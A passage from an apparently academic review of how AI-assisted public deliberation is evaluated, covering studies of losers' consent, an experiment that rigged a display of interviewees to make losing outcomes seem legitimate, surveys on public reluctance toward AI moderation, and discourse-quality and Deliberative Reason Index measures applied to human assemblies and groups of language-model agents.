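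Revel and colleagues asked whether online platforms must tolerate more toxic comments to represent every sizeable group. In their experiments with comments on campus protests, they improved representation without making the conversation worse by their other measures. That is encouraging for debates where people express legitimate views rudely. But filtering for politeness doesn't help with the 12 households, because they could ask for the passports in civil language.

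The same veto could protect the pickers if they were included in the group. When 40 pickers joined the 50 households in a simple vote, the pickers lost by 50 to 40. A veto would not have helped them if the only options were to keep or return the passports, because 44 per cent of two options is less than one. With ten statements on the list, the pickers could block all three that let the farmers keep the passports.

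## Experiments and surveys on whether people accept the outcome

Even when a group combines its members' views carefully, some members usually get a result they didn't want. For example, if votes at 16 become law, opponents will share elections with voters they consider too young. Losers' consent is the acceptance of a decision by those who wanted a different one. Christopher Anderson and colleagues used the term as the title of their 2005 book about elections. In an election, the losing side can be almost half the country and could do great damage by refusing to recognise the result.

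A decision can get a high average rating without the losers' consent. Suppose 60 people get the result they wanted and 40 don't. If 90 per cent of the winners and 40 per cent of the losers call the process fair, 70 of the 100 people call it fair, although most of the losers don't. An evaluator needs to report the losers' answers separately.

### Fair procedures and favourable results

Social psychologists have asked since the 1970s whether a loss bothers people less when they think the procedure was fair. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker compared courtroom procedures in the laboratory and found that people thought a trial fairer when each side could present its own case, even if they lost. Tom Tyler interviewed more than 1,500 Chicago residents about the police and the courts. People who felt that officials had treated them fairly were more likely to see the law as legitimate, and fair treatment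 mattered more than whether they had got what they wanted. In a 1996 review, Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld concluded that people care most about the procedure when the outcome goes against them.

Research on political decisions has been less encouraging. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Peter Esaiasson and colleagues found across many experiments that fair procedures made people more willing to accept decisions, but that getting the outcome they wanted had a far larger effect.

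The two lines of research may differ partly because they studied different settings. People see for themselves whether a police officer listens politely, but few ever see how a council reached a decision. Surveys like Tyler's also have trouble separating the effect of procedure from that of outcome, because a driver who gets off with a warning may remember the officer as fair for that reason.

People may also judge a procedure by features that theorists consider secondary. *Mini-publics* are small groups of citizens, usually chosen at random, who discuss a public question. *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, which presents a Finnish experiment with 2,992 people, reports that the public generally trusts such groups, but often for different reasons than democratic theorists would expect.

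### An experiment in which everyone lost

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied losers' consent by asking 181 American online workers to vote on three proposals, then telling each participant that the result was the opposite of how they had voted. The proposals were a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for domestic over foreign job applicants.

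About half the participants had earlier taken part in a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and their experience of the three topics. About half saw an interactive display of other people's views before they learned the result. The experiment varied these two conditions independently, which produced four groups of 42 to 48 people.

Each figure on the display represented one interviewee. Its horizontal position showed how strongly the language model GPT-4.1 expected that person to support the proposal, and its height showed how relevant their experience was. The model correctly predicted which side interviewees voted for 82 per cent of the time. Participants had to open three profiles, one each of a person with low, medium and high predicted support. They could read extracts from each interview and listen to the recordings. On average they opened four profiles and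 listened for six minutes. Participants without the display went straight from their vote to the result.

All the participants then answered a questionnaire. The table compares three of the groups with the fourth, which had neither the interview nor the display. The figures for the group that had both are the sum of the two separate effects and their interaction. All figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

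| | Display only | Interview only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the decisions | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the process | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Willingness to comply | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

If answers follow a bell curve, an increase of 0.71 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 76 per cent of it. The evidence that the display affects understanding and trust is strong, but the evidence on willingness to comply is weaker, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.64.

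The compliance result looks even weaker when the questions behind the score are considered separately. With the display, participants agreed more that the decisions were legitimately created. But their agreement that they would adhere to decisions even if they disagreed with them, the statement closest to losers' consent, rose by only 0.14 points, which could easily be due to chance. The decisions also had no effect outside the experiment, so nobody had to comply with them.

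The display hardly changed participants' measured support for the policies, although they said they had learned more about the topics and had changed their views somewhat. They rated others as more rational and more worthy of respect, but became no more willing to interact with them. This fits the idea of losers' consent quite well, because the participants came to trust a process whose results they still opposed.

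The interview reduced the display's effect on trust, from an increase of 0.71 among people who had not been interviewed to 0.18 among those who had. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse when the outcome went against them. If so, residents whom a council asks for long, personal contributions may be harder to satisfy when they lose.

The comparison group received only a bare result, and Fulay and colleagues admit that this condition may have been artificially weak. In later interviews, people who had not seen the display asked for vote totals and the other side's reasons. A single page with both might have raised their trust as much as the display did. The experiment can't show which part of the display mattered. Because nobody won, it also can't show how the display's effect compares with that of winning.

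### Manufactured legitimacy

To make the announced results believable, the researchers had to show each participant a crowd that seemed to disagree with them. They did this by selecting which interviewees appeared. Each interviewee *i* had a predicted support score, *s<sub>i</sub>*, and received a weight, *w<sub>i</sub>*, that affected their chance of selection. With *n* interviewees, the researchers chose the weights that minimised

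$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w_i-\frac{1}{n}\right)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i=1\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i s_i=\text{target},$$

with every weight between 0 and 1. This keeps the weights as equal as possible while moving the average support to a target.

If four people's support is 20, 40, 60 and 80, the true average is 50. Weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 raise the average to 60, and the same weights in reverse order lower it to 40. By choosing the weights, an organiser can make the group appear to favour either side without changing anyone's words or scores.

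The researchers wanted participants who opposed a proposal to see a crowd with average support of 75 per cent, and those who supported it to see one with average support of 25 per cent. They couldn't reach these targets with the interviews they had, but they got close enough to show each group an outcome it didn't want. On the minimum wage, opponents saw a crowd with average support of 63 per cent and learned that the proposal had passed. Supporters saw one with average support of 41 per cent and learned that it had failed.

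With the display, participants still agreed more strongly that they trusted the legitimacy of the votes (by about 1.5 points on the questionnaire's scale) and that they understood how the decisions came about (by about 1.1 points). But the researchers had fixed every result to contradict the participant's own vote, and participants could not learn this from the display. They had therefore become more confident in a false explanation.

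The recordings seem to have helped make the false total convincing. One interviewee suspected that the percentages were not real until they heard their own voice in the display, which convinced them that the profiles were genuine. The profiles were genuine, but the selection was biased. Another interviewee, who had not seen the display, correctly called the process "rigged".

The researchers had a good reason for the deception, because they needed people on both sides to lose under similar conditions. An organiser with worse motives could use the same method to make an unfair procedure seem legitimate. A council could also mislead people accidentally. If it shows only the recordings that residents agree to publish, and supporters of a scheme agree more often than opponents, the display will exaggerate the scheme's popularity.

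The idea that people can value having a say even when it changes nothing predates AI-assisted agreement. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some students comment on a work target before an experimenter set it, let others comment only afterwards, and gave the rest no say. Students who commented afterwards thought the procedure was fairer than those with no say did, but less fair than those who commented beforehand did. Similarly, Fulay's AI interview raised agreement with "I felt heard during this process" by about two points, although nothing people said could change the result they saw.

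Two participants on opposite sides could have discovered the deception by comparing screens, since one would have seen that the wage rise had passed and the other that it had failed. This suggests that organisers of real consultations could guard against such deception with little effort by publishing one fixed total, the rule for choosing which profiles to display, and the average for all participants. Anyone could then check their own display against the overall results.

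### The AI penalty

People must agree to take part in a deliberation before they can accept or reject its outcome as participants. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) tested whether the use of AI discourages people from taking part. In February 2025, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,850 people in Germany, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan.

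The survey described 12 tasks involved in running a public discussion, such as recruiting a balanced group, summarising contributions, checking facts, translating and dealing with disruption. Each respondent read descriptions of six randomly chosen tasks, three attributed to AI and three to people. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in joining such a session. They also answered five questions about its expected quality, including whether they trusted the process and whether it would make room for a variety of views.

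Respondents were less interested in sessions that used AI, by 0.30 points (about 0.15 standard deviations), and expected lower quality from them, by 0.29 points (about 0.22 standard deviations). Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the AI penalty. It is much smaller than the effect of Fulay's display on trust. Respondents stated their interest in a survey, so the penalty doesn't show how many people would turn down a real invitation.

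The penalty varied by task. Respondents particularly disliked using AI to summarise contributions, organise arguments and combine opinions, which is what AI mediators mainly do. They rated AI fact-checking about as highly as fact-checking by people, even though Jungherr and Rauchfleisch consider current AI less suited to it. People may therefore object less to machine errors than to having a machine decide what they meant. This comparison between tasks was not in the registered plan, so it is more tentative than the overall result.

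Attitudes to AI explain much of the difference in how strongly people are put off. The penalty on willingness grew by 0.13 for each point on a scale of how risky respondents considered AI. Someone with otherwise average attitudes who rated the risks two points above average would have a penalty of 0.56, compared with 0.04 for someone two points below. The penalty was also smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI or thought it could have human qualities such as a sense of humour. Attitudes to technology in general made no difference.

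This could skew a discussion even if its members match the population in age and education. Suppose a city invites 1,000 people, half of whom are worried about AI, and 10 per cent of the unworried accept but only 7 per cent of the worried. The meeting then has 50 unworried members and 35 worried ones, so the worried make up half of those invited but only 41 per cent of the members. That could easily change a recommendation on whether the police should use facial recognition. It may matter less for a recommendation on the voting age, unless opinions about AI are correlated with opinions about young voters.

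The bias could also reduce the wider public's trust. In a survey experiment with 1,308 people, Germann found that involving a mini-public can make people see a decision process as much more legitimate, but warned about the effect of even minor biases in its membership. To reduce the bias, an organiser could ask about attitudes to AI in the recruitment questionnaire and set a quota for them, as for age or region. Offering a human facilitator to those who want one would also help, though the organiser would have to check that both versions of the process treated people alike.

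Jungherr and Rauchfleisch caution that the penalty may differ in other countries and could change as people get used to AI. Their survey is from early 2025, and people have quickly become more familiar with AI since then.

### People who have used an automated moderator

People who have taken part in discussions with an automated moderator are much more positive. The longest record comes from a video platform at Stanford University designed for Deliberative Polling. In this method, a cross-section of the public answers a questionnaire, discusses the issues in small groups that don't have to reach agreement, questions experts, and then answers the questionnaire again.

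The software manages a queue of speakers, who get up to 45 seconds each, and privately encourages quiet members to speak. It intervenes when someone uses uncivil language. The members themselves vote on whether they have finished with a topic. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025.

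*Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023), an early evaluation, examined a Japanese poll on the platform. Participants were about as satisfied as those in an earlier in-person meeting on a similar topic. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes a larger American event in 2021, in which 962 people discussed climate and energy policy in 104 groups. They rated the platform at least as highly as earlier participants had rated projects with human moderators. Both comparisons were between separate events, so differences in the participants or topics could have hidden a difference between moderators.

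A Finnish experiment avoided this problem. Lovio explains in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* that the organisers randomly assigned participants to discuss citizens' initiatives on drugs and fuel taxes on the automated platform, or with a human moderator either online or in person. The researchers found that the setting had no significant effect on how people experienced the discussions, and almost everyone considered the event a success. Opinions also shifted in the same direction in all three settings. Gelauff and colleagues add in their 2026 chapter that a similar audio-only experiment in Nepal mostly confirmed these findings.

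These ratings are good evidence that people will accept software that manages a queue. They are much weaker evidence about software that summarises opinions or writes a group's statement, because the platform did neither in the discussions that participants rated. Participants can see when they lose a turn in the queue, but they may never find out that a summary of a thousand comments left out their argument.

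### Why imagined and experienced AI may differ

The German respondents and the Finnish participants were reacting to different things. The German respondents read a short description that varied mainly in whether AI or a person did the job, so they had little to judge by except their existing views of AI. The Finnish participants spent a weekend talking to other people, with the software mostly in the background. When they called the event a success, they were probably thinking of the conversation and the experts as well as the moderator.

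Experience may also remove some fears. Fulay and colleagues questioned people after their experiment, and many had found the AI interviewer easier to talk to than a human, who might have judged them. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments likewise preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that direct experience might make people more supportive, but point out that most people have to decide whether to take part before they have that experience.

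Another possibility is that sceptics chose not to take part. The Finnish organisers recruited from a random sample of 30,000 people, and about 2 per cent of that number took part. Random assignment made the three settings comparable, but it couldn't make the participants representative of people who ignored the invitation. The German survey includes many people who would never attend, so both results could be accurate even if using AI changes nobody's mind.

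A two-stage experiment could separate these explanations. A city would say clearly in half its invitations that AI will summarise the discussion, and in the other half that a person will. The difference in acceptances would measure the real penalty. The city would then ask those who accepted whether they would mind a change of facilitator, and randomly assign those who wouldn't mind to AI or a person. Experience would be the better explanation if people who had expected a person were just as satisfied with AI, while selection would be the better explanation if only those who had signed up for AI were satisfied with it.

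### What acceptance data can show

Questionnaires are the right way to find out whether participants felt able to speak and whether they would come back, because only participants can say. Answers from people on the losing side can also warn an official that a decision will meet resistance, although people's later behaviour is better evidence than their stated intentions. After a dispute about parking permits, a council could compare how many people on each side pay the fee, appeal, or attend the next meeting.

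Low trust can also reveal a fault that the organisers missed. If people who write in a second language consistently report that the summary distorted their views, an evaluator should compare their contributions with the summary to check whether they are right.

High trust is evidence of a fair procedure only if people would trust an unfair one less. Suppose 80 per cent of participants trust a fair process and 75 per cent trust a rigged one. An observer who considers the two equally likely, and learns that a randomly chosen participant trusts the process, should raise the probability that it is fair from 50 to only 52 per cent (0.80 / (0.80 + 0.75)). If only 20 per cent trusted the rigged process, the same answer would raise the probability to 80 per cent. Fulay and colleagues did not test an honest version of their display, so their experiment doesn't show how well participants could have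 distinguished the two versions. Future studies could include both, and researchers could prefer designs that people trust only when the trust is deserved.

People's feelings about a procedure don't reliably reflect other facts about it. For example, participants can't tell whether the people they were shown resembled everyone who took part, but an evaluator can check this using the original contributions and the selection rule.

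In the charity experiments, Parisi and colleagues used the transcripts to check participants' impression of inclusiveness. They measured how unequally members took part by the variance in the number of messages each sent. The variance was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with one that summarised and 2.14 with one that asked questions, so neither facilitator made much difference. The transcripts also suggested that facilitators had shifted some of the donations by repeating one member's unusual proposal in a summary, which could give it more weight in the discussion.

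The remedy depends on whether the process failed inspection or failed to win acceptance. If the records show a sound count but the losers distrust it, the organiser can publish the records and let the losers' own representatives repeat the count. If the records show that the system left out 200 comments, the organiser should run the process again with those comments included, even if 95 per cent of participants called it fair.

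## Measures of how well a group has reasoned

Votes and questionnaires can't show whether the members of a group took in one another's reasons. Five people may approve a statement about a voting age of 16 because they thought the question through together, or because the wording offends nobody. Political scientists have developed measures meant to distinguish these cases without needing a right answer or asking participants whether they liked the result. Some score the discussion, and others compare what people believe with what they choose.

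### Scoring the discussion

The best-known way to score a discussion is the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003. It draws on Habermas's account of how people should argue with one another, and researchers first used it on parliamentary debates. Coders read a transcript and rate each contribution. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (Flechtner, 2025) lists five criteria: whether people can take part freely, how fully they justify their positions, whether their reasons appeal to the common good, whether they show respect, and whether they look for solutions others could accept.

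In the group discussing the voting age, a member who said only "I'm against it" would score close to zero. A member who said that 16-year-olds learn too little about politics at school, and that she would reconsider if this changed, would score well for giving a reason and suggesting a way forward. She would get the same score whether or not her claim about schools was true.

The index works best for comparisons. Bächtiger and Lindell point out in *“Benchmarking” Deliberative Quality across Sites* that research has not established a threshold that separates high quality from low. The index may also favour formal argument, whereas Iris Marion Young and Lynn Sanders have argued that deliberation should make room for stories and rhetoric too. A 17-year-old who described caring for a disabled parent might change more minds than a speaker who gave three numbered reasons, but could get a lower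 score for justification.

Coding by hand is slow, so researchers have automated it. Behrendt and Wagner (2024) describe AQuA, in which small language models each score one feature of a comment, such as whether it gives reasons or uses sarcasm. AQuA then combines about twenty of these scores into one, with weights that reflect how ordinary readers judged similar comments. The scores agreed well with human coding on data the models had not seen in training.

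### Reflection with an AI before a discussion

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, used a version of the DQI to test part of the "AI Reflector" that Revel and Pénigaud had proposed. They randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to spend seven minutes in one of three ways. Some talked to a chatbot that asked about their views, what they knew, what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. It never argued for a side. Others answered similar questions in writing without help, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The participants then formed 391 groups of three, and each group discussed one of three policies by text chat: work requirements for Medicaid, live facial recognition by the police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting.

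Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, so about 62 per cent of them did better than the median video group. They also scored 0.27 higher than groups that had reflected alone. Reflecting alone did not detectably improve scores compared with the video, and it left people with slightly more extreme views. The whole benefit seems to have come from groups whose members disagreed at the start, where the chatbot raised scores by 0.38. The 88 groups without opposing views scored about the same in all three conditions.

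The same language model, Gemma 4, guided the reflection and scored the discussions, which is a weakness because people who had just talked to Gemma might have picked up a style that it rates highly. Li and colleagues compared its scores with another model's, checked 108 messages by hand, and found good agreement. This makes a large bias unlikely, but human coders who scored every transcript without knowing which condition it came from would give stronger evidence.

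The chatbot doesn't seem to have pushed people towards a particular conclusion. About 30 per cent of people changed their rating of the policy while using the chatbot, compared with 17 per cent of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, however, opinions had moved by about the same amount and in the same direction in every condition, so the chatbot mainly made the change happen earlier. Better arguments in the chat are a gain, but the index doesn't measure whether the three members came to understand the issue more similarly.

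### High scores without an exchange

Some evidence suggests that people respond to the qualities the DQI rewards. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analysed 6,232 statements from 116 discussion groups. After members spoke in favour of a position, their group's opinion tended to move towards it, and this link was stronger when they justified the position well. The link was no stronger when the argument was new. These are correlations, and a group can also move towards a position that is well argued but wrong.

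Experiments with AI agents show more directly that a discussion can score well even when nobody is listening. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had groups of six agents debate Korean policy questions for three rounds. The agents gave reasons, replied to one another and often changed sides. The researchers then ran the same agents in a "sealed monologue", where each saw only its own earlier contributions. The monologues scored at least as high as the debates for justification, respect and concern for the common good. In five of the six models tested, opinion also ended up divided in almost the same way as in the debates.

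Debates in which no agent changed its mind scored 1.95 out of 2 for respect, compared with 1.25 for debates in which some did. The two groups scored about the same for justification. Nobody has shown that human discussions can score as well without any exchange, but an evaluator who has only the score can't rule that out, particularly if participants use AI to write their contributions.

### Meta-consensus and the Deliberative Reason Index

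The political theorists Simon Niemeyer and John Dryzek proposed a different goal for discussion, called meta-consensus. This is a shared understanding of which considerations matter and how they bear on the options, whether or not people agree on the conclusion. They distinguish agreement on which values are legitimate, which factual beliefs are credible, and which options are worth considering. For example, supporters and opponents of voting at 16 could come to understand why they disagree if they accepted that turnout, maturity and fairness to the young all matter, and saw that anyone who puts maturity first will probably prefer a voting age of 18.

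Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, use the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) to measure how well a group has reasoned. Before and after a discussion, each participant privately rates 20 to 40 statements about the issue and ranks a short list of options. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate two correlations, one for how similarly the pair rated the statements and one for how similarly the pair ranked the options. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 means the opposite order. If people connect reasons to choices in the same way, the two correlations should be close, whether the pair agrees or disagrees about the issue.

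In the form that Flechtner gives, the index is

$$\text{DRI}=1-\frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\left|c_{ij}-o_{ij}\right|,$$

where *c<sub>ij</sub>* is the correlation between persons *i* and *j* on considerations, *o<sub>ij</sub>* is their correlation on options, and *n<sub>p</sub>* is the number of pairs. Three people form three pairs:

| Pair | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on options | Gap |
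|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Ana and Cara | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ben and Cara | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The gaps add up to 0.8, so the score is 1 − (2/3) × 0.8, or about 0.47. Ana and Ben lower the score most because they rank the options identically but their reasons are much less alike. Ana and Cara are the most consistent pair, although they agree on little.

A whole group can therefore agree and still score badly. If five people rank the options in exactly the same order, but their ratings of the considerations have an average correlation of only 0.3, the average gap is 0.7 and the score is −0.4. They agree on a policy but have no common reason for it, and may disagree once someone has to work out the details. A group split into two camps, with nearly opposite rankings and nearly opposite views of what matters, scores 0.8 if its average gap is 0.1.

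### What happens in human assemblies

Niemeyer and colleagues applied the index to 19 forums, most of them mini-publics. The score rose in 16 of them, and the average change across all 19 was an increase of about 0.11. The largest change they describe was in a citizens' jury of 12 people in Queensland, Australia, which considered what to do with a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. Before the jury met, its members agreed fairly well on the considerations but not on the options, and the score was −0.07. Niemeyer and colleagues blame this mismatch on slogans from environmentalists and developers, which had divided people who cared about similar things. After the discussion, the score was 0.49.

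Such a rise could have other explanations, such as conformity. If members had copied one another's choices without adopting the reasons, the gaps would have grown and the score would have fallen. They might have copied both choices and reasons, but the gaps also shrank among people who continued to disagree on both, and everyone answered in private. Taking the survey twice doesn't seem to be enough to raise the score, because a control group in a Swedish study did only that and showed no improvement. The effect of information is harder to separate from that of discussion, and Niemeyer and colleagues accept that information alone can raise the score somewhat.

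Scores rose most when organisers had given members time at the start to get to know one another and draw up their own rules for discussion, especially on complicated issues. Longer forums did no better than shorter ones. A mediator that collects paragraphs written in private by strangers leaves out this preparation.

### Groups made up only of AI agents

Flechtner scored groups of AI agents on both the quality of their discussion and their DRI. In two thirds of the 1,980 runs, five agents discussed a topic from a real citizens' assembly for two rounds and completed the survey before and after. The other third had no discussion, to show how much the agents' answers would change without it. The runs covered 12 topics and 11 combinations of models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The table gives the main results, where diversity is the average distance between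 two members' survey answers.

| | AI groups | Human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse quality (AQuA, 0 to 4) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in DRI | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Diversity before discussion | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Diversity after discussion | 6.8 | 17.6 |

The AI groups' discourse quality was about as high as people's, though the human figure comes from a separate European event, not the 12 assemblies. Their DRI rose less than a third as much as the human groups' did, even when the agents were instructed to consider other perspectives and avoid early consensus. The AI groups also started with about a third of the diversity of the human groups. People's views came closer together during discussion, while the agents' views moved slightly apart. In the transcripts, agents rarely defended incompatible positions and usually added detail to a position they already shared.

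The gain varied widely by topic. It was about 0.24 for a question about replacing a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, but negative for Swiss healthcare reform and for the regulation of begging in Uppsala. Flechtner concludes that AI groups do better on practical questions than on ethical ones. This is plausible but not established, because there were only 12 topics and the results for single topics aren't statistically significant after correction.

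Some of the lack of diversity comes from the design. Most groups consisted of five copies of one model with the same instructions, and Flechtner set the models to give their most likely answer every time, so the copies could hardly start far apart. They may also have had little room to improve, because if every correlation between them is above 0.9, no gap can exceed 0.1 and the score is already at least 0.8. But the design can't explain all of it, since groups that combined models from different developers reached a diversity of only about 9.5, half the human level.

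The second survey may also have discouraged the agents from changing their answers, because it reminded them of their earlier ones before asking again. Jang and colleagues found that about half of their agents changed sides in a debate without a reminder of their starting position, and far fewer did after a one-line reminder. Repeating Flechtner's study without the reminder would show how much of the shortfall the reminder caused. *Can LLMs deliberate?* presents the simulation software as an open benchmark, so other researchers could run this test.

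### Giving the agents different personas

A natural remedy is to give each agent a different point of view. Flechtner tried this in a pilot with 60 runs, three topics and two models. He sorted the members of each real assembly into five clusters by how they had rated the considerations, and had a language model write a description of each cluster's outlook. Each agent in a group then received one of the five descriptions.

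Diversity rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level. The DRI did not improve, and may have fallen slightly. In the human assemblies, agreement on options had grown by 0.10 and agreement on considerations by 0.08. Among the agents, agreement on considerations grew by 0.07, but agreement on options didn't change. Flechtner describes this as reversing the human pattern, in which people adjust their choices to fit the considerations they share.

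The pilot is too small to be conclusive, and its instructions may have affected the result. They told each agent to adopt its viewpoint "consistently in both survey responses and deliberation contributions", so an agent that changed its ranking after a good argument would have come close to disobeying. A fairer test would give the agents the same starting views but tell them explicitly that they could change their minds.

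### Evidence from newer models

Jang and colleagues tested models released later in 2026, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, and also found too little variety in their answers. They gave GPT-6 Sol the profiles of 640 imaginary Koreans and asked it to answer national surveys as each of them. Two profiles of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of answers 46 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for two real people with the same characteristics.

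Jang and colleagues then simulated a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. Among real participants who took a side, support for finishing the reactors stayed at about 59 per cent during the final three-day session. The simulation used 498 agents built from the records of people surveyed at the start. After three rounds of debate, support among the agents was between 31 and 49 per cent, depending on the model, so every simulation reached the opposite verdict from the real panel. The simulated debate was much simpler than the real session, which had experts and moderators. That could explain the wrong verdict, but not why agents that couldn't see one another reached similar results.

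In all six models, agents were also less likely to change sides when the researchers attributed an argument to another participant than when they gave no source. When the researchers presented the same argument as something the agent itself had said earlier, 81 to 93 per cent changed sides. If this is general, agents in a discussion may mostly be persuading themselves.

How much disagreement remains depends partly on the task. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had AI agents represent simulated people and draft rules for large groups of cooperating AI systems. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. When the researchers instead asked agents to divide a fixed budget among four priorities, the results varied more. A text can satisfy everyone by leaving out the hard choices,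 but money spent on one priority is not available for another. An organiser who wants to know what people disagree about should therefore ask them to make a trade-off.

### Whether people reason together through a mediator

All these results concern AI agents in discussion with other AI agents. They are good evidence that such groups don't yet reason as citizens' assemblies do, and a good reason not to use them in place of an assembly. They don't show that people who reach an agreement through an AI mediator have not reasoned together. Those people bring their own diverse views and may think hard about what they read, even if a group of language models would have done poorly.

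On this second claim, Flechtner's argument is more modest than his title suggests. He points out that the high ratings in the Habermas Machine experiments have two possible explanations. Participants may have absorbed one another's reasons through the statements, or the machine may have found wording that people with different reasons could all accept. He calls the result "underdetermined", not wrong. He also doubts that language models can predict people's rankings well, because the models' own rankings are often incoherent. This objection is weaker, because predicting someone else's ranking is a different task, and the participants ranked the leading statements themselves.

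A commentary in Communications of the ACM goes further and, like Palomo Hernández, denies that private mediation is deliberation. The dispute is partly about the word "deliberation". If deliberation requires people to answer one another, private mediation doesn't qualify, but its users could still come away with a better shared understanding of the issue.

In an experiment with 746 people, Anthis and colleagues found that participants changed their views on policy more when they joined a discussion themselves than when an AI agent spoke for them. This suggests that taking part directly may make a difference, but the other speakers were AI agents in both cases, and a larger change in views is not necessarily a better one.

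To test the claim properly, researchers could randomly assign groups to discuss the same question in one of four ways:

1. The members talk to one another with a human moderator.
2. They write opinions and critiques for an AI mediator, which produces a group statement from them.
3. They write the same texts, but the statement they receive comes from another group's opinions on the question.
4. They read balanced information for the same length of time and have no contact with anyone's views.

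Everyone would privately complete the same DRI survey before and after, and rate the result. If scores rose about as much with the mediator as in live discussion, and more than in the other two conditions, it would be hard to defend the claim that mediated groups don't reason together. If members rated the statement highly but the DRI rose no more than it did from reading, the mediator would have produced acceptable wording and little else. The third condition, a statement from strangers, serves the same purpose as the sealed monologues. If that statement worked just as well, the members would have learned from a good text, not from one another. The experiment would need many groups, because a group of five has only ten pairs and its score is therefore unstable.

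### Objections to the DRI

A consistent group can still be wrong. Suppose all five members believe the mistaken Austrian finding about early voters, give it great weight and rank votes at 16 first. Their reasons and choices fit together perfectly, so the index would not reveal the error. The village that agreed to keep its fruit pickers' passports could also score close to 1. If every household rated the farmers' need for certainty as the main consideration and ranked keeping the passports first, all the gaps would be close to zero. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) lists knowledge gains, the DQI and the DRI as candidates for a benchmark of deliberation. A knowledge test could detect the Austrian error, but not the injustice to the pickers.

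A group's score can also rise because members leave. In one of the 19 forums, on climate change, the strongest sceptics left once they realised that their views would not prevail, and the score improved after that. An evaluator should therefore report how many people dropped out and what they thought, and calculate the change only for those who answered both surveys. Even these steps don't show what the group would have scored if the sceptics had stayed.

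The index also assumes that disagreement about reasons should lead to proportionate disagreement about choices. Two people might rate 29 of 30 statements identically but differ on whether voting is a basic right. If that one consideration outweighs the rest for both, they can reasonably rank the options in opposite orders. This would score as a large inconsistency on the index, although each could explain exactly where they disagree.

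Random answers can also produce a misleadingly good score. Under the formula above, people who rated 30 statements and ranked five options at random would score about 0.1, not zero. Veri (2026) found in *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index* that random answers scored much higher in a version that compares two halves of a group, about 0.39 in groups of 30 and 0.68 in groups of 100. Veri, who helped invent the index, proposes a correction for cases where both correlations are close to zero. It reduced these scores to 0.13 and −0.09 and hardly changed the results of most of the real assemblies he checked. Without a correction, careless or machine-generated answers could look like shared reasoning.

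The most serious difficulty is the choice of statements. Suppose a survey on the voting age has fifteen statements about practical matters, such as how to register young voters, and five about fairness and maturity. Supporters and opponents agree on the practical matters, so their correlation on considerations is high even though they rank the options in opposite orders. This mismatch gives the group a low score. If the researchers remove ten of the practical statements, the group scores better even though nobody's opinions have changed. Whoever writes the list also decides what counts as a relevant consideration, which may be what the group disagrees about.

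Researchers usually take the statements from interviews and media coverage. In his thesis, Flechtner warns that this relies on a few interviews and on the judgement of whoever selects from them, without a standard method. He developed a system that uses a language model to extract statements from many news articles, and applied it to Swiss health costs. The system covers more material, but it will still miss arguments that newspapers ignore, and the test then depends partly on which statements the model selects as important. If an AI mediator and the survey used to evaluate it rely on similar models, both may miss the same objection.

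For these reasons, scores from different surveys are not directly comparable. A group with a DRI of 0.5 on prisons didn't necessarily reason better than one with 0.4 on the voting age. A change in a group's score on the same survey is more informative, especially when compared with a control group. Researchers can also let people on each side propose statements before the discussion, then recalculate the score many times with some of the statements left out. If the improvement disappears when two or three statements about school lessons are left out, it depended more on which statements were in the survey than on how the group reasoned.

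## AI in real consultations and assemblies

In most of the experiments so far, participants had nothing at stake. Public consultations and assemblies can affect people's income or business, and governments already use AI in them. They usually use it for simpler tasks than writing a group statement, such as sorting thousands of comments by topic so that officials can count them. A consultation, in which a government publishes proposals and invites comments, need not end in agreement. But officials may treat the counts as a report of what the public wants, so it matters whether the counts are accurate and the process was fair.

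### Cosmetic procedures in Scotland

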